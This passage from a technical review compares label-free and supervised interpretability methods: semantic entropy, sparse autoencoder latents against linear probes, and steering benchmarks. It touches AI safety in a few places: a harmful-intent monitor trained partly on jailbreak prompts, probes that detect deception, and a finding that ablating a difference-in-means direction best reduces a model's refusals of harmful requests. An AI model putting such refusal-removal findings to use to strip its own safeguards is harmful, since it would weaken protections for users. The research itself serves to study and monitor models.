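| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| None (probability of the answer) | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Stacey and colleagues tested eleven trained methods on two models and four kinds of shift. In those 88 comparisons, only one method beat the probability the model assigned to its answer, scoring 0.59 against 0.57, and that method used the probability as an input. On short answers, training on correctness labels from other datasets generally worked worse than using no labels.

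The results were different for long answers, where the same probe scored 0.32 on familiar data and the answer's probability did no better than chance. No method scored above 0.12 under any shift. Part of the difficulty is deciding which long answers are correct. On medical questions, a probe trained on one automatic grader's scores reached 0.39 when the same grader evaluated the test, but a probe trained on another grader's labels scored −0.08 when the first grader evaluated it, even without a shift.

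These experiments didn't include semantic entropy probes, but they are relevant to the 2024 result because Kossen and colleagues applied their probes to activations from a single token. Stacey and colleagues found that averaging activations over the whole answer made little difference on familiar data but improved the average score under shift from 0.20 to 0.27. A correctness probe that used averaging might therefore have come closer to the entropy probe's performance. The entropy probe might also improve with averaging, so the size of its advantage over a well-designed correctness probe remains unknown.

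The two kinds of signal also work well together. Stacey and colleagues combined their best probe with the answer's probability, giving the probe half the weight on examples close to the training data and none on distant ones. On short answers, the combination scored 0.66 and 0.67 on familiar data, better than either signal alone, and performed as well as the answer's probability alone under the larger shifts.

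### Grammaticality from scrambled sentences

Labels can also come from the way researchers construct the data. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words, or shuffling five neighbouring ones. They trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies, and used held-out sentences of the same kind to choose which layer to probe. No one judged any sentence, but the researchers had to know that such damage usually makes a sentence ungrammatical.

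They then tested the probe on three English benchmarks of grammatical judgements and compared it with the average log-probability that the model gives to each sentence's words. The table shows the range of AUROCs across six models.

| Benchmark | Probe trained on scrambled sentences | Sentence probability |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (pairs with one small difference) | 0.71–0.79 | 0.58–0.62 |
| CoLA (single sentences) | 0.75–0.82 | 0.63–0.69 |
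| SyntaxGym (targeted constructions) | 0.57–0.69 | 0.51–0.54 |

The probe did worse than sentence probability at distinguishing plausible sentences ("The actor won the award") from implausible ones ("The actor won the battle"), so it isn't simply a better measure of how likely a sentence is.

As a supervised comparison, Wang and colleagues trained probes on BLiMP's labels. These probes reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98 on the scrambled sentences, while probes trained on the scrambled sentences reached 0.71 to 0.79 on BLiMP. The difference doesn't show which training data are better, because a scrambled sentence is much easier to spot than a subtle agreement error.

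For the smallest Llama model, Wang and colleagues also trained probes on labelled benchmarks in six languages and tested each probe on the other five. For each test language, the table compares the best of the five probes trained on other languages with the probe trained on scrambled English.

| Test language | Scrambled English | Best probe from another language's labelled benchmark |
|---|---|---|
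| Swedish | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Dutch | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Russian | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Japanese | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Scrambled English did at least as well in every case, although most scores were low. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker transfer from other languages to the dominance of English in the model's training, so the advantage may come from the language rather than the type of label. Benchmark labels can also bring in irrelevant cues. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes on one grammatical phenomenon and tested them on others. The probes transferred better between datasets with similar sentences, though similarity did not account for all of the transfer.

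### Whether the model's own signal is easier to learn

A common explanation for these results is that a model's own signal is closer than an external label to what the model represents. Wen and colleagues tested this by randomly changing labels until they were exactly as accurate as those from internal coherence maximisation. The model's own labels worked substantially better as examples in a prompt. The researchers suspect that these labels fit the model's understanding of the task. Another possibility is that the model mostly mislabels hard claims, whereas random changes also mislabel obvious ones and make the task less clear. Neither explanation implies that a model's labels are better than correct ones.

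Similarly, Kossen and colleagues' probes predicted semantic entropy from activations more accurately than correctness probes predicted correctness. One of their two explanations fits the results better: correctness probes learn facts about the training data, such as which subjects the model knows well, and these stop being useful on a new dataset. The other is that correctness labels may be worse because they are external and noisy. But if noise were the main problem, the correctness probes should also have done worse on familiar datasets, where the two kinds of probe performed about equally. The grammar probes also count against the common explanation, since their labels came from scrambling rather than from the model.

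Labels that a model produces itself also inherit the model's errors. If a model always gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, its semantic entropy is zero, so the wrong answer looks reliable. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions that models often repeat confidently. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58 for telling right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. Internal coherence maximisation has a similar limit. It did no better than guessing when Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, because nothing the model had learned about good poems pointed to that rule.

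Such errors are hard to notice. *Three Concrete Challenges* warns that people would use these methods mainly where they have no labels to check the results, so a method could fail silently until the consequences became serious. Even a modest number of correctness labels may help. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), semantic entropy detected wrong trivia answers better than a correctness probe did for Llama and Ministral models, but the probe was better for Qwen, which gave many wrong answers with near-zero entropy. The probe could still tell some of these from correct answers, and combining the two signals usually worked better than either alone.

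## Sparse autoencoder latents against linear probes

Researchers can also combine labels with label-free structure by training an ordinary classifier on a sparse autoencoder's latents. The autoencoder learns its dictionary, the set of latents and their directions, without labels, but the classifier is supervised. It is compared with a linear probe trained on the raw activations with the same labels. If the classifier outperforms the probe, that would show that label-free structure helps a supervised classifier, but not that labels are unnecessary.

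### Reasons to expect a gain or a loss

A probe trained on a few examples can easily separate the classes by luck, because it can combine an activation's thousands of numbers in so many ways. If a few latents match properties that the model represents, a classifier restricted to them has far fewer combinations to choose from. In the simple model used earlier, 64 labels gave 55% accuracy because the target's direction could lie anywhere in 4,096 dimensions. If researchers knew that it lay within a particular 16 of them, the same formula would give 81%. In practice the labels also have to pick out the 16 latents, which reduces this advantage. Researchers also hoped that a classifier with a few meaningful inputs would rely less on spurious cues and so work better out of distribution.

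Latents can't contain information that the activation lacks, because the encoder computes them from the activation alone. They usually contain less, because the reconstruction is imperfect. For example, if an autoencoder's only latent has the direction (0.6, 0.8), the activations (2, 1) and (1.2, 1.6) both give that latent a strength of 2. No classifier on the latents can then tell the two activations apart, but a linear probe on the activations can. With enough labels, the best classifier on the activations must therefore do at least as well as the best one on the latents.

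That argument covers the best classifier of any kind, but researchers mostly use linear ones. A linear classifier on latents can detect some things that a linear probe on activations can't, because the encoder sets weak latents to zero and so isn't linear. Suppose a target is present whenever an activation lies far from zero in either direction along v. No single threshold on the position along v detects the target, but one latent can respond to large positive positions and another to large negative ones, and their sum detects it.

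In practice too, probes sometimes predict better from latents than from raw activations. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) compared how well probes could predict a language's family, syntax and phonology (its sound system) from each. In the early layers of Llama 3.2 1B, latents gave better predictions for all three, but raw activations gradually overtook them in deeper layers. In Gemma 2 2B, raw activations were consistently better for family and syntax, and latents for phonology.

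### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for conditions in which the benefit of a few meaningful inputs outweighs the loss of information. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page and whether one sentence implies another. Their main experiments used activations at the last token from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. They trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the classes. They compared it with five methods trained on the raw activations: logistic regression, PCA followed by logistic regression, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

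The researchers asked whether latents would help someone who already had those five methods. For each task, they chose the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. They then repeated the choice with the latents included. If they had chosen by test score, adding the latents could not have looked harmful, because the maximum of a longer list is never lower. Choosing by validation score can show harm. For example, if the latents score 0.91 on validation and 0.88 on the test, while the best rival scores 0.90 on both, adding the latents lowers the result by 0.02.

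With 1,024 training examples, or as many as the dataset had, the latents had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. The information objection predicts this result when labels are plentiful. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in four ways.

| Difficulty | What changed | Comparison | Effect of using latents |
|---|---|---|---|
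| Few labels | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Toolkit with and without latents | No average gain |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% of examples positive | Toolkit with and without latents | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels flipped at random | Latents against logistic regression | No average gain |
| Shifted data | Eight datasets with translated text, altered names or harder examples | Latents against logistic regression | Often worse |

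The last two cases use direct comparisons because validation data with wrong labels, or from the wrong distribution, can't identify the best method. In the other cases, the latents didn't improve the toolkit's results, even though they scored best in validation, and so were selected, on up to 40 datasets.

Latents should have helped most when there were few labels. They may have failed because the same few labels also had to be used to select the latents from a dictionary of at least 16,000. Another possible reason is that the usual penalty on large weights already prevents much of the overfitting that latents would have prevented.

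Across eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, newer autoencoders performed slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Autoencoders that let more latents be active at once did better. This fits the information objection, since these autoencoders can usually reconstruct the activation more accurately.

### Reading the whole text

An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that a classifier using latents was slightly better at detecting misuse of biology than a baseline using raw activations. Both used max pooling, which takes the highest value of each latent or activation dimension anywhere in the prompt instead of its value at the last token. Max pooling suits latents, because a latent for a particular virus should be active wherever the virus comes up, but it suits raw activations poorly, because a single dimension usually has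 no meaning of its own.

Kantamneni and colleagues examined this on 60 of their datasets. Last-token latents beat the baselines on only 2.2% of datasets, whereas max-pooled latents beat last-token baselines on 19.6%. The researchers then gave the raw activations a more suitable kind of pooling, called an attention probe. It learns two vectors, q and v, and gives a text the score

s = Σ wₜ(hₜ·v), where wₜ = e^(hₜ·q) / Σ e^(hᵢ·q).

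Here hₜ is the activation at token t, and the sum in the denominator runs over all tokens i. The vector q determines how much each token counts, and v determines what the probe measures at each token. If hₜ·q is 0, 0 and 3 for the tokens of a three-token text, their weights are about 0.045, 0.045 and 0.91, so the score depends mostly on the third token.

The researchers then used validation to choose between pooled and last-token versions of both the latents and the linear probes, and the latents' share of wins fell to 8.7%. More than half of the latents' earlier wins had come from pooling over the whole text rather than from using latents.

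*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that adding a prompt about the task made probes on raw activations significantly better, particularly with little training data or out of distribution. Researchers had expected latents to have an advantage over raw activations in those conditions.

### The living-room latent and the grammar latent

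Latents come with descriptions, so Kantamneni and colleagues could investigate why classifiers built on them did badly on shifted data. One possibility was that the classifiers relied on irrelevant latents. For three of the shifted datasets, the researchers took the eight latents that differed most between the classes and ranked them by the relevance of their descriptions. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC on two of the datasets, by 0.024 and 0.052, but the shift had reduced performance by much more.

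The other possibility was that relevant latents don't work on the new data. The latent most relevant to detecting the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and not active at all on the French one, so its description, "mentions of living rooms", was too broad. Training an autoencoder rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents, and a latent for the English phrase can serve that purpose as well as one for the concept. A latent can therefore match the target almost perfectly in the training data and still be too narrow.

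The researchers found a more favourable case in CoLA, a collection of sentences with grammaticality labels. One latent out of a million was active on ungrammatical text and had an AUROC of 0.76. Many of the sentences on which it disagreed with the labels did look ungrammatical. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote contradicted the original label for 25% of them. They compared three classifiers trained on the original labels: one on this latent alone, one on 128 latents, and a logistic regression on the raw activations. On the sentences with wrong labels, the single latent was the most accurate, the 128 latents came second, and logistic regression was considerably less accurate than both.

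This result may arise because a classifier with one input has little capacity to learn the annotators' systematic mistakes. But the three classifiers agreed with the majority vote about equally often over all the sentences, so the single latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. There are three times as many of those, so a 15-point lead on the mislabelled sentences, for example, would mean a 5-point deficit on the rest. The majority vote also came from language models, whose standard of grammar the latent may reflect. The latent was not necessary for finding the bad labels, since logistic regression also disagreed with the labels on many sentences that were truly ungrammatical.

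### Google DeepMind's study of harmful intent

In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well latents detect harmful user requests. They expected latents to do worse than linear probes on familiar data but to generalise better. Their 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. To some harmful requests they added jailbreaks, wording meant to get around a model's safety training. They also created harmless prompts that look harmful, such as ones that only ask how many words a dangerous request contains.

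The 3,850 prompts in the shifted test came from other collections. They used two jailbreaks that were not in the training data, along with new harmless tasks, such as repeating a dangerous request in capitals. A linear probe on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on the shifted ones. No single latent could fit the training data, but about 20 together could. Those 20 or so were nearly perfect on new prompts of the familiar kind but clearly worse than the linear probe on the shifted ones.

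Google trained its public autoencoders, even those for the chat model, on ordinary text, so they might have lacked latents for what happens in conversations. Smith and colleagues fine-tuned the autoencoders on conversations, including the model's own replies. This closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Several variations on the procedure, including training new autoencoders from scratch on chat data, made little further difference.

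Information lost in reconstruction may explain part of the remaining gap. The researchers trained one linear probe on the reconstructed activations, which draw on every active latent, and another on the originals. With the public autoencoder, reconstruction lowered the probe's score by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on shifted ones. Fine-tuning the autoencoder on conversations reduced the loss on shifted prompts to 0.039. A developer who checked the autoencoder only on familiar prompts would therefore see almost none of the loss.

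Smith and colleagues suggest several other explanations. Harmful intent, as the datasets define it, may not be a simple combination of a few concepts that the model uses. If it is, the autoencoder may have learned those concepts badly or missed some of them. The autoencoder may also represent spurious cues just as well as it represents relevant properties, in which case training a classifier on its latents would not favor the relevant ones. They suspect a mixture of these.

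The comparison somewhat understates the value of latents, because the researchers had used them to clean the training data. In an early version of the data, a latent for question marks was among the best at separating the classes, since only the harmless prompts included questions. Correcting such flaws also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned to detect them. But latents may not have been necessary to find the flaws. Kantamneni and colleagues also used latents to discover a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing, where the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They then showed that they could have found it by running a logistic regression probe over ordinary text, because the probe responded most strongly to punctuation.

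Partly because of these results, the DeepMind team gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. It also cited similar findings elsewhere, including a study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which linear probes detected deception better than latents did.

### Whether the test measures the quality of latents

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that experiments like these don't test whether latents are good. He argued that a classifier on a few latents might not generalise much better than a linear probe, even if the autoencoder split activations completely into human concepts. He thought the experiments instead test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. He said this might have been true, but he found the arguments for it fairly weak.

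For example, suppose that labels for harm depend equally on 200 concepts. A perfect dictionary would have a latent for each, but a classifier restricted to 20 latents could use only a tenth of the concepts. A linear probe could use all 200, so it would outperform the classifier even though the dictionary was perfect.

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote both the DeepMind study and the 113-dataset study, replied to Marks that people care about detecting harmful intent, so it counts against latents if linear probes can do it and latents can't. He would have accepted latents doing slightly worse than probes, but thought a large gap meant the autoencoder had failed to find the right concepts. Nanda's argument is convincing about whether to use latents for detection, but less so about whether the latents are faulty, since he allows that harmful intent may not be a single concept in the model.

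A later result supports Marks. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose encoder or decoder stayed frozen at random values. When classifiers used five latents, the partly random versions trailed by only 3% to 8%. If random directions can do nearly as well as learned ones, neither a good nor a bad score on this kind of task is strong evidence about the quality of the latents. Marks thinks it is fairer to have people choose which latents a classifier may use, based on their understanding of what the latents mean.

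### Detecting personal data for Rakuten

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes the most practical success for latents. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has a commercial interest in the result. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents. To protect its users' privacy, Rakuten needed a detector that could be trained on synthetic messages and still work on real ones, in both English and Japanese.

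The researchers trained an autoencoder with 32,768 latents on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, using English and Japanese web text. A classifier on these latents then predicted whether each token was part of an item of personal data. The classifier, which Rakuten put into use, found more of the personal data than any probe on the raw activations, and its performance fell considerably less from synthetic to real messages.

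Goodfire used the classifier that worked best, of those it tried, on each type of input: a random forest for the latents and XGBoost for the raw activations. Both consist of decision trees, which usually split the data on one input at a time. This suits latents better than raw activations, because a single latent may correspond to a property, whereas raw activations spread a property over many numbers. Goodfire also tested attention probes, which don't have this disadvantage. On real messages, they did better than XGBoost on raw activations but worse than the random forest on latents, so the choice of classifier probably explains only part of the difference.

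DeBERTa, a language model considerably smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, was fine-tuned on the same task with labels. It matched the latents at finding items with exactly the right boundaries and did better when finding half of an item was enough. Goodfire argues that latents are practical because a company that already runs Llama and the autoencoder can add a new detector at little cost, without changing the existing ones.

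Goodfire offers several reasons why its results differ from earlier ones. The shift from synthetic to real messages may be larger than the shifts in other studies. Its dictionary had 8 latents per activation dimension, while most earlier dictionaries had 32, and a smaller dictionary may split concepts less finely. The task also required a decision about every token, and much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support.

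Tests on the training distribution give some support to the last reason, since latents beat raw activations on Japanese and mixed data, but not on English. But the Japanese test used a different version of the model and a different autoencoder. The autoencoder had also trained on web text written by people, while the probes on raw activations trained only on synthetic messages, so the advantage may have come partly from more realistic unlabelled data. When Goodfire deliberately mislabelled some of the training data, latents generally did better than raw activations, even in English.

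### Other studies that favour latents

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, used every latent instead of selecting a few. They added up each latent's strength over all tokens in a text, set totals above 1 to 1 and the rest to 0, and trained a logistic regression on the result. For detecting toxic text in five languages, they report F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90, against 0.80 to 0.85 for raw activations. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that the detector flags.

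The probe on raw activations used only the last token, so this comparison has the same flaw that Kantamneni and colleagues identified. They had also tried replacing latent strengths with zeros and ones, without a significant improvement, so pooling is the most likely source of the advantage. When Gallifant and colleagues trained on one language and tested on another, using all the latents gave the highest peak scores, but selecting 10 to 50 latents gave a better average and more consistent results. This is some evidence for the original idea that a classifier with fewer inputs transfers more reliably, but it compares two ways of using latents rather than comparing latents with a well-designed linear probe.

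In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. They then trained linear classifiers to predict an image's class from either the autoencoders' latents or the raw output of three image models. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy in per cent on ImageNet's validation images and four shifted sets.

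| Test images | DINOv2, raw | DINOv2, latents | CLIP, raw | CLIP, latents | ResNet, raw | ResNet, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 83.2 | 83.8 | 79.7 | 81.9 | 80.1 | 78.3 |
| New photographs | 75.0 | 75.5 | 70.2 | 72.5 | 68.6 | 66.4 |
| Sketches | 62.2 | 63.4 | 53.5 | 53.8 | 28.8 | 25.4 |
| Difficult photographs | 58.2 | 61.8 | 42.1 | 39.6 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Artistic renditions | 75.2 | 66.3 | 57.5 | 55.8 | 27.3 | 23.2 |
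| Average of the four shifted sets | 67.6 | 66.7 | 55.8 | 55.4 | 32.4 | 29.4 |

On average, latents score slightly worse than the raw classifiers for DINOv2 and CLIP and clearly worse for ResNet, although Olson and colleagues conclude that latents improve generalisation. For DINOv2, latents do better on three of the four shifted sets, but a loss of almost nine points on artistic renditions more than cancels those gains. The researchers acknowledge that more tuning might raise the raw classifiers' scores, which would further weaken the case for latents.

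Results are also mixed when the target is whether a question has an answer. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, trained on questions about short passages, some of which didn't contain the answer. On new questions of the same kind, the best single latents reached an accuracy of about 0.8 and linear probes reached 0.9. On equations with a missing value, several latents and the linear probe did well. On questions about celebrities, the linear probe did badly and a few latents did considerably better. On yes-or-no questions, the latents did badly. Using more latents improved accuracy on questions like the training ones, but never beat the best single latent on the other datasets.

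Heindrich and colleagues found good latents for equations, celebrities and yes-or-no questions in an earlier layer, but a search on the training questions would not select them. PCA had the same problem in the earlier example with a spurious cue, where misleading labels favoured the wrong component. An autoencoder may contain a latent that works in the new setting, but researchers may need labels from that setting to find it.

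### Better dictionaries and very few positive examples

If poor dictionaries cause the losses, better ones should reduce them. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial data, where they knew the true direction of each property. A classifier that used the true directions reached about 97% accuracy on new combinations of properties at every size they tested. Sparse autoencoders learned directions that were substantially wrong. Keeping those directions but replacing the encoder with a new optimisation for each activation barely helped, so the directions were the main problem. More training data did not let the autoencoders catch up with linear probes either.

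On real activations, the choice of dictionary made much less difference. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B on eight text-classification datasets and found an average accuracy of 94.6% with sparse autoencoders, 95.6% with linear probes and 95.8% with their slower way of learning the dictionary. The slower method beat sparse autoencoders on all eight datasets and linear probes on six. The training and test texts came from the same distribution, so this experiment didn't test whether the large advantage on new combinations carries over to language models.

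In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026), Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues tried to reduce feature absorption, a problem that arises because an autoencoder can keep fewer latents active by merging properties that often occur together. For example, a latent for words that start with S may end up responding only to short ones. The researchers replaced 30% of the tokens in the training text with dots to break up such patterns. On the eight shifted datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, this raised the latents' average AUROC by 1.48 points for Pythia 160M and 2.4 points for Gemma 2 2B, but probes on raw activations still did better.

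Latents may also have an advantage when people have only a handful of positive examples and a language model writes the rest. In Tyagi and Heimersheim's experiments on spam emails, classifiers on 1,024 latents kept improving even when synthetic examples increased the positives to ten or twenty times the original number. Linear probes stopped improving at the highest ratios, and a simpler probe that compares each activation with the two class averages became much worse. Synthetic examples tend to resemble one another, and a classifier on latents may be less likely to learn their shared style. This explanation would also fit Goodfire's results with synthetic messages. But on spam text messages, the highest ratios did not consistently help.

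### Conditions that separate wins from losses

Many of the wins for latents arise because they draw on more text than the probe does. Latents pooled across tokens often beat probes that read only the last token, but pooling the raw activations for the probe too removes much of that advantage. Pooling matters less when the model already gathers the relevant information at one token. Smith and colleagues suspect this happened in their study, where reading only the token that ends the user's message worked about as well as pooling over the whole prompt. Their linear probe was almost perfect, so latents could add little.

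How well latents perform also depends on the target. Smith and colleagues observe that, in the 113-task study, latents did better on simpler datasets, where a single latent was highly relevant, than on subtler ones. Detecting harmful intent or whether a question is answerable appears to require many latents, or different latents in different settings. Even for a simple target, the latent has to be as general as the target, and the living-room latent was not.

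Latents may outperform probes when the training data are poor, but the evidence depends on what is wrong with the data. Latents had no average advantage across the 113 datasets when labels were randomly flipped, although Goodfire found an advantage on its own task. The stronger results involve flaws that a probe can learn, such as the style of synthetic text or consistent errors in grammar labels. An autoencoder trained on varied, realistic text has not seen those flaws, so its latents are less likely to match them. Researchers could test this explanation by using the same pooling and classifier for raw activations and latents, and varying only how realistic the labelled data are.

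## Steering with unsupervised directions against supervised vectors and fine-tuning

A direction that tracks a property is enough for detection, but steering requires one that changes what the model does. PCA, sparse autoencoders and difference in means all find directions from activations alone, without using the model's output. Gradient training uses the output by adjusting a vector until adding it makes the desired responses more probable.

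### Why a direction that detects a property may not cause it

Suppose an activation contains two numbers that are always equal, and the model's output depends only on the second. A probe that reads the first number predicts the output perfectly, but changing only that number does not change the output.

Guo and colleagues use this example and also prove a general result about edits that push an activation in a direction in which it never varies on ordinary text. No statistic computed from natural activations and outputs, such as a correlation, a difference in means or a probe's weights, can determine the effect of such an edit, because two models could produce the same outputs for every natural activation and respond to the edit in opposite ways.

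A probe can also be a poor steering vector because it uses numbers unrelated to the target to cancel noise. Suppose the first number in an activation is y + t, where y is the target and t is the topic, and the second number is t alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, with weights (1, −1), and recovers y exactly. But steering along (1, −1) changes the second number as much as the first, even though only the first depends on y. If topics are balanced between the classes, steering along the difference in means changes only the first number. This may be one reason a difference in means can steer better than a probe that detects the target equally well.

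Researchers who can run the model can estimate the effect of an edit from its gradient:

change in output ≈ Δ·g,

where Δ is the edit and g lists how fast the output changes with each number in the activation. In the example with two equal numbers, g is (0, 1). An edit of (1, 0) therefore has a predicted effect of zero, which is correct.

Guo and colleagues tested this on autoencoder latents in four language models. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", ablating the latent that their statistical method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but the overall results agree with it. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear probe.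 The probe did worse than guessing partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong, and it read only the last token, where many of the latents were never active.

The gradient is reliable only for edits of moderate size. Its predictions were badly wrong for most latents when steering at five times a latent's highest observed activation. The method also needs a specified output, here the probability of the right answer, so it isn't entirely label-free.

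### AxBench

Wu and colleagues made the broadest comparison of steering methods in *AxBench*. They used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tested two layers each of Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The steered model had to follow ordinary instructions while working the concept into its response. A language model then gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

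3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

or zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent, relevant response that only partly includes the concept scores 3/(1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5.

The table gives averages over the models and layers. The last column shows how often each method beat the autoencoder latent chosen by its description, with ties counted as half a win.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) | Wins against latents |
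|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | – | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 | 88.8% |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| Latent chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 | – |
| Latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
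| PCA on differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 | 45.8% |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 | 43.1% |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| Trained steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 | 34.3% |

Prompting and fine-tuning did far better than every label-free direction. Responses steered with latents had an average overall score of 0.165. Since any overall score above zero is at least 1, at least 83% of these responses failed completely on one of the three criteria. Prompting also improved with model size, from about 0.7 on the smaller model to about 1.07 on the larger, while latents stayed between 0.14 and 0.19.

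The label-free latents beat two supervised methods, the linear probe and the trained steering vector. The win over the probe fits the argument about noise, because the probe was one of the worst methods for steering even though it was nearly the best at detection. The benchmark somewhat favoured the latents, since its concepts came from the latents' descriptions.

The trained steering vector's score is weak evidence about supervised steering in general, because ReFT-r1, which also trains a single direction using example responses, scored about 20 times higher. Wu and colleagues fitted the steering vector to work at its own length, but in the test they multiplied it by a strength based on the concept's highest detection score, so they may never have tried a suitable strength.

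For every method, stronger steering made responses less relevant to the instruction. In the earlier layers, steering too strongly also made the concept itself less noticeable. At any given level of relevance, ReFT-r1 was best at including the concept.

### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

In *AxBench*, using labels to choose a latent improved detection but not steering, because the labels showed only which latents were active on texts containing a concept.

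*SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) addresses this problem by giving each latent two scores. The input score measures how well the latent describes the text that activates it, and the output score measures whether amplifying the latent promotes the words associated with it. Few latents score highly on both. Discarding latents with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective, and the researchers consider the result competitive with supervised methods. The output score comes from the latent and the model's response to it, so the filter needs no labelled examples of the target.

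Two to three times the *AxBench* average would be 0.33 to 0.50, which is above the score for difference in means and slightly below the score for ReFT-r1. But if a concept has only one matching latent, discarding that latent removes the concept from the test. The remaining concepts may be easier for supervised vectors too, so a fair comparison has to test both methods on the same concepts.

Guo and colleagues also found that selecting latents by their effects works better than selecting them by correlation. On new prompts, ablating the latents chosen by gradient changed the output more in every combination of model and task. This comparison measured only the size of the change, so a developer would also need to check that the change is the desired one.

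Wu and colleagues mention a more favourable result for latents. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) used them to stop a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for matching text) in its code. No alternative they tested prevented regular expressions better without doing more damage to the model's other abilities. This task may suit latents because regular expressions have a distinctive form that a single latent could represent, and because the goal is to suppress something the model already does.

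### Directions from the model's vocabulary

A steering direction can also come from the matrix that turns a model's final activation into a score for each possible next token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to activations from earlier layers. To steer towards coffee, researchers raise the score for "coffee" above all the others, then use an approximate inverse of the matrix to convert the scores back into an activation. The method requires no training data.

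Bhalla and colleagues tested the logit lens, which needs no labelled examples, on four language models with 210 open-ended prompts and ten topics such as coffee, chess and San Francisco. For edits of the same size, it generally made the model mention the topic more often than sparse autoencoders, linear probes or supervised steering vectors did.

The test suited the logit lens because every topic was a word or short phrase, and an output succeeded if it referred to the topic. A concept such as honesty has no single word for a model to repeat. Prompting still did better than the interventions, which often made the text less coherent.

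### PCA and the Assistant Axis

Zou and colleagues popularised steering with PCA in *Representation Engineering* (2023). Later benchmarks use a version that pairs activations at random, subtracts one from the other, scales each difference to length one and runs PCA on the results. Without the scaling, this would be almost the same as PCA on the activations themselves, because the differences between random pairs have twice the covariance of the activations and therefore the same principal components. That may explain why PCA on the differences and PCA on the activations scored so similarly in *AxBench*.

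In *SteeringControl*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) compared PCA with difference in means on safety-related behaviour. They steered Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to refuse fewer harmful requests, hallucinate less and show less social bias, and measured side effects on behaviour such as flattery and moral judgement. Ablating the difference in means had the largest intended effect but also the most side effects. PCA generally had a smaller intended effect and fewer side effects.

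Labels may not explain this difference, because the methods also applied their directions in different ways. Only the two methods that ablated a difference in means did well at reducing refusals. A third method added a difference in means to the activations, as the PCA method did with its own direction, and did not do well. For refusals, how researchers apply a direction may matter more than whether they use labels to find it. The PCA method also wasn't fully label-free, since the researchers used labels to check the direction's sign and tuned its layer and strength on validation data.

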